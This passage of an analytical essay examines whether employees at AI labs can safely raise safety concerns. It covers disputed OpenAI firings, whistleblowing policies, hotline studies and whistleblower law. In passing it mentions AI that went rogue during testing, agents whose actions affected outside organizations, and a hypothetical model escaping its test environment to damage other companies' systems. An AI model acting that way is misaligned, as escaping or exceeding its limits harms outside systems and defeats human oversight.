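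| Balesni's contact with safety organizations | OpenAI told him he spoke to them too much. He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property | It has not identified anything he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting and later asked for its removal, which the IT staff failed to carry out. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It has referred to rules on accessing information but not described the episode |
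| The Information's article on Astra | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work | It has not publicly named them as the source |
| A board-level memo | Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and the rumor rests on a mistake | It has not discussed the memo publicly |
| The real motive | OpenAI used pretexts to punish them | It fired them for repeated violations |

OpenAI has described METR's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it involved that work. METR declined to comment.

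Both accounts of Balesni's case could be partly true. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Those executives could have supported the project without approving every document he sent. Someone who could compare the originals with what he shared might be able to tell whether he removed enough detail.

Wang's case is different because it doesn't involve outsiders, and she agrees she opened the email. If her account is right, dismissal was a harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. That could discourage other employees, including those who never speak to an evaluator, from admitting errors. OpenAI says each of the three broke its rules more than once, but it hasn't said what else Wang did.

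OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employer may have good legal and security reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, but those don't explain why, as Korbak says, OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. Balesni has invited the company to write to the three directly, which it could do without publishing anything.

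How OpenAI treated other employees would be more informative than further statements. The accusation of a pretext becomes much more plausible if other people on the Hugging Face investigation sent METR similar material and kept their jobs. If OpenAI has also dismissed employees who mishandled similar information but had never been outspoken about safety, its explanation becomes more plausible.

The researchers' account is also incomplete, because their letter doesn't identify a specific internal safety report that OpenAI punished them for. The letter is mainly about how they worked with people outside the company, so even if it is all true, it is stronger evidence of a crackdown on outside contact than of retaliation for reporting a hazard to a manager.

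OpenAI says its policies were clear, but also says it agrees with recommendations that include clarifying how employees may work with outside experts. Both statements can be true if its rules on documents were clear but its rules on collaboration were not. Korbak says the collaboration rules that applied to his work were unclear because OpenAI was still writing some of the relevant policies during the investigation.

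### Fear after the firings

Korbak and colleagues write that before the firings, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" at OpenAI. They have good reason to criticize the company, so their account is fairly strong evidence that open disagreement was normal on their teams. It may not have been normal throughout OpenAI, however, and the safety executive who had opposed the plans for erotica might have described the company differently.

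The researchers argue that the firings, and what OpenAI said about them, made colleagues afraid. Wang wrote on X that the message to those who remained was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". No survey or count of reports supports this claim, and the researchers had already left, so they were relying on what colleagues told them. OpenAI's leaders evidently thought staff needed reassurance, because the memo told them that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

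The firings could silence an employee who thinks OpenAI's account is probably true, even if that account is entirely accurate. With the invented starting values in the earlier formula, an employee stays silent once they estimate the chance of punishment at more than 12.5%. Suppose an employee puts that chance at 10% if OpenAI's account is true and 20% if the researchers' account is true. If they think OpenAI's account is 70% likely to be true and the researchers' account 30% likely, they will estimate the overall risk at 13% and say nothing.

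Fear of talking to outsiders can also reduce internal reports. Before going to a manager, the researcher with the one-in-five result may want an evaluator at METR to look at the test. If that conversation now seems dangerous, the researcher has to build the case alone or report a result that looks less certain. This raises k, the formula's term for the effort of reporting, even if nobody would punish the report itself.

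OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the dismissals. It said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and Achiam had warned in 2024 that product teams would exclude safety researchers who might publicize what they heard. If the three did pass on confidential material, dismissing them might make executives more willing to keep safety staff in sensitive meetings. But unless other employees know what the three did wrong, they can't be sure that following the rules will keep them from being fired.

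Counting internal reports before and after October 1 would not show which effect was larger. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activities at the time and notifying organizations the agents had affected, so employees were probably finding more problems than usual.

### Later pressure on OpenAI

The dispute continued through October. Roose and Newton (2026) report in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* that Balesni and Korbak, in their first interview since the firings, repeated their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

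"Whistleblower" is an awkward description of the three researchers. They deny leaking anything and say they spoke to outside experts because their jobs required it. Written rules against retaliation usually protect someone who reports wrongdoing to a manager or an authority. They may do little for an employee who shares technical details with a private evaluator as part of routine work, although the evaluator could be the first person to recognize a hazard in those details.

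Public promises gave the researchers some leverage. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September commitment on outside evaluators, and the company publicly reaffirmed it the next day. But repeating a promise is easy, and the evidence of leverage would be stronger if evaluators received the promised access and OpenAI published the rules for working with them.

### Critics who had left, and critics without names

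In early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic about why he had quit. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the failures this approach inevitably produces were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

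Robinson criticizes how OpenAI manages risk, and his criticism could hold even if no one silenced him, because well-meaning people can discuss a danger freely and still release the next model on schedule. His old job suggests he knew how OpenAI presented its safety work to outsiders, which makes it notable that he published his criticism as a former employee.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, gives the broadest account of opinion inside the labs. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also told Axios they feared executives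 would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were.

These critics took different precautions from the people who had signed the July letter.

| Who spoke | Main claim | Criticized their own employer? | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the July letter | Governments should prepare ways to pace AI | No | Employed and named |
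| Hubinger and Marks | AI could kill everyone | Not explicitly, though Hubinger called Coxon "correct" | Employed and named |
| Coxon | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing irresponsibly | Yes | Had quit |
| Robinson | OpenAI relies on trial and error | Yes | Had quit |
| Employees who spoke to Axios | Executives may put profits first | Yes | Anonymous |

The clearest criticism of a specific employer came from people who had left or who spoke anonymously. Named employees who stayed mostly discussed a danger shared by the whole industry. This is roughly what the suppression view predicts, but people with the strongest objections are also the most likely to resign, whatever the messaging rules. These statements were also all public, and an employee who avoids criticizing OpenAI on X may criticize it every day in meetings.

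### Why employees talk to reporters

An employee's anonymity in a leak is evidence that they fear speaking to outsiders, but it is weak evidence that they are afraid to speak to a manager or that internal channels have failed. OpenAI, for one, treats unauthorized disclosure to the media as misconduct, so an employee who describes an unreleased model to a reporter risks dismissal even if the company welcomes every internal objection.

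The Axios report is better evidence of lively debate than of silence, because employees who argue about whether to stop training new models have not accepted that some subjects are off limits. But it doesn't establish who takes part in these arguments. If researchers only discuss the question over lunch with colleagues who agree with them, their concerns may never reach anyone who can stop a release.

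Employees may complain that executives are out of touch because bad news is softened before it reaches them, as it was at Nokia, or because executives heard the news and reached a different conclusion, which employees then describe as not understanding. Both companies' leaders had warned about AI publicly for months, so they almost certainly knew about the general danger, but they might still not know about a particular failed test.

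Employees who fear that executives will choose profits mainly doubt that speaking up will change anything. Sherf and colleagues linked such doubts mainly to speaking up less, not to withholding concerns. An employee who still argues internally but expects to lose might well turn to a reporter. Lively debate and a weak channel to the decision-makers would then be part of the same problem.

Two dozen sources can't show how common this is. Even if all of them were current employees, they would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. They also chose to talk, and someone frightened enough to withhold a test result from a manager would probably not tell Axios about it.

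The companies' replies suggest that the general worry had reached their leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed a recent model's training so it could improve security. Neither spokesperson said whether an employee's objection led to these steps. If the companies disclosed who first asked for a delay, and how long the request took to reach someone who could grant it, outsiders would learn more about internal reporting than from another two dozen anonymous interviews.

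## Speak-up policies and whistleblower channels

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say that their staff have a formal way to raise concerns. A good channel could offset strict control over public statements, because an employee who isn't allowed to contradict the company publicly could still get a test result to someone with the power to act on it. But employees will use a channel only if they know about it and expect it to be safe and worthwhile.

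### What hotline records show

The best data on hotlines come from outside AI. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed more than a million reports by employees of US public companies, using records from NAVEX, a large hotline provider. Companies with heavier hotline use had fewer lawsuits and lower fines and settlements. A company one standard deviation above the average in use had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

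This would be expected if many reports often mean that staff report a large share of the problems they notice, as at the invented Company B. It could also mean that well-run companies both welcome reports and avoid lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety at an AI lab, because a failed safeguard may harm nobody for years.

Employees also expose wrongdoing to outsiders, and often suffer professionally for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

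Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where an insider can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In the earlier formula for a single report, such a reward raises B, the benefit of being heard. An AI researcher who reports a dangerous model cannot hope for a comparable reward unless the danger also involves a securities violation.

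The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. About 75% of recipients had first tried to report the problem inside their company, according to a 2021 figure cited in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That figure is weak evidence of how well internal channels work, because it leaves out people whose company fixed the problem, who gave up, or whose tip led nowhere.

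The share of SEC whistleblower award recipients who first reported internally does not show how well internal channels work. Suppose 1,000 employees in one industry report violations internally. Their companies fix 970 of the problems, and the other 30 employees go to the SEC and win awards, as do 10 people who went straight there. In a second industry, companies fix only 100 of 1,000 reported problems, 870 employees give up, and the other 30 win SEC awards, as do 10 people who went straight there. In both industries, 75% of the recipients reported internally first, even though companies fixed 97% of the reported problems in the first industry and 10% in the second.

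AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Whether these people face a higher risk of retaliation depends on how many whistleblowers start that way. If 95% do, their risk is the same as that of other whistleblowers, but if only 75% do, it is about six times as high. The 75% figure describes award recipients, not all whistleblowers, so it can't establish the actual difference. People who report internally first probably do face a higher risk, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about.

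Based on such figures, the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest (AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026)). If AI employees follow this advice, internal reporting will fall even at a lab with no messaging rules.

### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

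OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI considers the new version the most comprehensive of any leading lab's and judges that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations for the old one.

An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the matter needs more attention. Examples of such concerns include insufficient protection against known misuse and gaps in testing or launch procedures, so the one-in-five result clearly qualifies, even if the researcher has run only a few tests. This should help people who stay silent because they think they need solid data first.

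The examples don't include a misleading public statement about safety. A statement that breaks the law would count as misconduct, but one that is merely outdated or too optimistic doesn't clearly count. The researcher can report that the safeguard fails, and would probably be protected for doing so, but the policy gives less support for also saying that the company should correct its public statement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found a similar gap. It scored how well each company protects people who report the suppression of safety results or the deception of the public, regulators or evaluators. OpenAI received 2 out of 10, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each received 10.

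OpenAI's Compliance team manages the company's anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, and decides with subject experts whether to escalate a concern. The 2024 open letter had asked for an anonymous process that reaches the board directly. Under OpenAI's policy, a concern reaches the board only if Compliance sends it, and AIWI found no way for an employee to appeal.

OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and that it can ask follow-up questions there without learning who they are. But a report's contents can still identify its writer, for example if it describes cyberattack prompts that only one person has run.

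Staff may also judge the Integrity Line by how the company handles leaks. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents to work out who had access to information that appeared in the press. The February 2026 report of this tool doesn't suggest that OpenAI used it on the line, but employees might still think of it when deciding whether to trust a promise of anonymity.

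OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns. Intentional violations of its AI safety policies count as misconduct, so how it handles a problem depends partly on how the employee describes it. A report that a safeguard is weak leads to a review, whereas a report that a team knowingly skipped a required test can lead to an investigation, with fact-finding and an update normally due within 30 days. An employee who badly wants an answer therefore has a reason to accuse a colleague, which many people would rather not do.

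Under the policy, employees who disagree with a decision should also consider whether leaders made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and after real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is reasonable advice for someone who was in the meeting, but other employees can't judge how good the debate was and might take the passage as a hint to let the matter drop.

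OpenAI's policy forbids obvious retaliation, such as dismissal and demotion, and subtler forms, such as repeatedly isolating someone who raised a concern. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so a bad review qualifies only if someone can show that the concern caused it. For certain misconduct cases, including discrimination and retaliation, staff may check on the person who raised the concern 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, but the policy describes no such check after a safety review.

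Protection for raising a concern doesn't cover everything an employee does to support it. OpenAI lists as misconduct improper system access, mishandling restricted data, and taking documents outside its systems when the law doesn't protect doing so. A company can therefore welcome a warning but dismiss the employee who raised it for how they gathered or shared the evidence, which is roughly how OpenAI explains the dismissals of October 2026. AIWI also says that a promise in a company policy may not be legally enforceable, since most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss employees at will.

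**Outside disclosure.** The policy protects reports to government authorities, but outside the European Union (EU) it promises no protection for talking to the press. In the EU, the law's limited exceptions for going public may also cover an employee who reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone may destroy the evidence.

### What the other labs publish

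Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a dedicated whistleblowing policy. The table shows what each of the five companies had made public by June 2026 and the overall score the Future of Life Institute gave it for policy quality.

| Company | Published | Unpublished | Who receives a safety report | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Figures on use | Compliance | 5.4 |
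| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Policies on other misconduct | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Whistleblowing policy | Unpublished | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Whistleblower and Complaint Policy; rules on AI risks, still in development | Under the planned rules, a governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | 4.7 |
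| xAI | A statement that staff may warn agencies about imminent threats to public safety | Whistleblowing policy | Unpublished | 1.0 |

Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. AIWI found the published policy's relation to the unpublished ones confusing. Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports. Its *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The researcher with the one-in-five result could post it in the forum, but could use the anonymous channel only if the failure might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy.

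The scores for Google, Meta and xAI are based largely on the companies' answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. Google scored 5.6, almost as much as Anthropic, even though outsiders can't read its policy. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so its score relies on its answers from late 2025, when it described its policy as non-public (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). xAI scored 1.0, partly because it has disclosed so little and the index gives zero wherever it has no information.

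Small differences between the scores mean little. The index gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy plainly provides for it. Changing that zero to a 10 would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6 and nearly close the gap with Anthropic. The index also gives OpenAI full marks for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI says the policy lacks one.

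A good policy can also coexist with harsh treatment of critics. Meta scored 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The agreement concerns her public statements, but current employees can learn about the penalty more easily than they can learn what happened to colleagues who used the hotline.

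### Use, outcomes and awareness

None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives, what they are about or how it resolved them. The index gave all five zero for measuring whether their systems work. It notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so confidentiality doesn't rule out publishing such figures. Anthropic has come closest. It commits to monitoring its system and having it reviewed internally and externally, and AIWI says the company informally shared some information about the system's use with METR, the outside evaluator.

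One sign of a healthy culture, under the index's criteria, is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The index's summary of the companies' records cites no such survey. A good annual survey would be more useful than another page of policy, particularly if it also covered whether staff knew where to report concerns.

Some evidence suggests that many don't. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, much like the damage Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared. Another thought going anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

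A third employee knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. The agreements apparently deterred this employee from contacting a regulator, although US law protects many such reports. This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, and an easy one to fix, because the company need only tell staff clearly what the agreements don't cover. But the example concerns reports to the government, and a few quotations can't show how many employees share the belief. Karl Koch of AIWI and his coauthors on the report favor stronger legal protection.

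Koch told Transformer that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He declined to name the company.

### Twenty-two cases

AIWI has also collected more than 70 cases of people who spoke up at AI and technology companies. It has published 22 of these, six named and 16 anonymous. The named cases cover Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signers of the 2024 letter, Frances Haugen, Timnit Gebru, and three people at Google, Tesla and Microsoft.

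Shane Jones's case at Microsoft is the most similar to the researcher's. Jones found that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures, reported this internally, and then went to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some safety features, and Jones was still working there when AIWI compiled the cases. Lukasz Krupski fared worse after reporting safety problems at Tesla, which put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but has not found another job.

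AIWI's case page lists four of the six cases as having started with an internal report, while its announcement of the cases implies that all six did. The six are far from a random sample, because every one of them eventually became public. Even in a random sample, four out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

For the same reason, it isn't surprising that every case had some effect on the company. AIWI counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that reaches the newspapers brings scrutiny almost by definition. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and 11 of the 16 involve OpenAI or xAI. That may be because these companies have more problems, worse internal channels, or more reporters writing about them. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask any of the companies for their side.

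The cases still show that a named employee can object publicly to a product and keep his job, and that winning in court doesn't necessarily repair a career.

### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate protects employees better if a court will enforce it. Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and few laws regulate how companies develop AI. An employee who warns of a serious danger may therefore have no legal protection, because nobody has broken a law.

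California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most capable models from punishing covered employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the employee's superiors as well as to authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notices of employees' rights, all of which the law requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

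The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who notices a hazard may therefore have no protection, although AIWI reads OpenAI's policy as opening the company's anonymous channel to everyone.

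SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. This gives the leverage view a legal basis. An employee who has reason to think a lab's precise claim about catastrophic risk is misleading can report a violation of the act without showing that the danger itself is catastrophic.

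US securities law similarly protects reporting. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, a company may not prevent anyone from reporting possible violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on this rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint also treated failure to meet public safety commitments as misleading investors. They point out that, oddly, by this reasoning employees of a company that made no safety commitments would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models were.

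Securities law also gives limited protection to employees who raise a concern with a manager first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, don't cover people who report only internally. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects some internal reports, but only about fraud and securities violations, and mainly at publicly traded companies. An employee who cares most about legal protection therefore has a reason to write to the SEC before or when they tell a manager.

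In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report potential breaches of EU law, and the AI Act has its own provisions for people who work with AI companies. The EU launched a secure reporting tool in November 2025. These protections extend to people such as contractors, job applicants and shareholders. They apply only to reports of potential breaches of EU law, but OpenAI's European appendix also covers good-faith reports when it is uncertain whether the law applies.

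The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would go further than current US law. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has occurred. Employees could report the danger to their boss, the Justice Department or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

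Such a remedy could change decisions even if it didn't make retaliation rarer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an employee withheld a contradictory test result because the expected harm from speaking (45) exceeded the value of being heard (30). If legal remedies halved the harm from punishment, the total harm from speaking would fall to 25 and the employee would report the result. But this assumes the remedy arrives in time. Aviation workers already have a dedicated whistleblower law, yet Wilson and colleagues note that the federal investigation of one Boeing employee's complaint took nearly four years.

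The bill has made little progress. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

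### One legal but dangerous practice

Suppose a privately held lab in California lets hundreds of employees use a new model for a month before outside testers examine it. An engineer who works on risk thinks the model could escape from its test environment and do perhaps $20 million of damage to other companies' systems. The lab has broken no law by testing in this order and has never said publicly which comes first. The example is plausible, since the AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

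If the lab has a policy like OpenAI's, the engineer can raise the concern with a manager or through an anonymous line, and the lab promises not to retaliate. If the lab breaks that promise, the engineer has little legal protection. SB 53 doesn't apply, because the likely damage is far below $1 billion and the lab hasn't violated the act. Nobody has misled investors. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts. Most states limit dismissals that violate public policy, but courts usually want the employee to name a specific law that the company broke.

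A few changes to the facts would give the engineer more protection for a report to a government agency.

| Change | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| None | Little or none |
| The damage could exceed $1 billion | SB 53 |
| The lab's published safety framework says that outside testing comes first | SB 53, because the lab may have made a false statement about following its framework |
| The lab told investors that outside testing comes first | Federal securities law |
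| The engineer works in New York | State law, if the danger to public health or safety is serious and specific |
| The engineer works in the EU | The Whistleblower Directive, if the practice may breach the AI Act or another EU law |
| Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal law, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |

In two of these cases, the engineer is protected only because the lab made a precise statement to outsiders. If its communications team or lawyers had replaced "outside testers examine every model before our staff use it" with "we take testing seriously", the engineer would probably have no protection, even with the same speak-up policy and the same danger. Vague messaging can therefore weaken an employee's legal position without restricting what anyone says inside the company.

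None of the changes clearly protects an engineer who asks an evaluator such as METR whether a concern is sound. Federal trade secrets law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer when reporting a suspected violation of law, but it makes no such exception for disclosures to a private safety organization.
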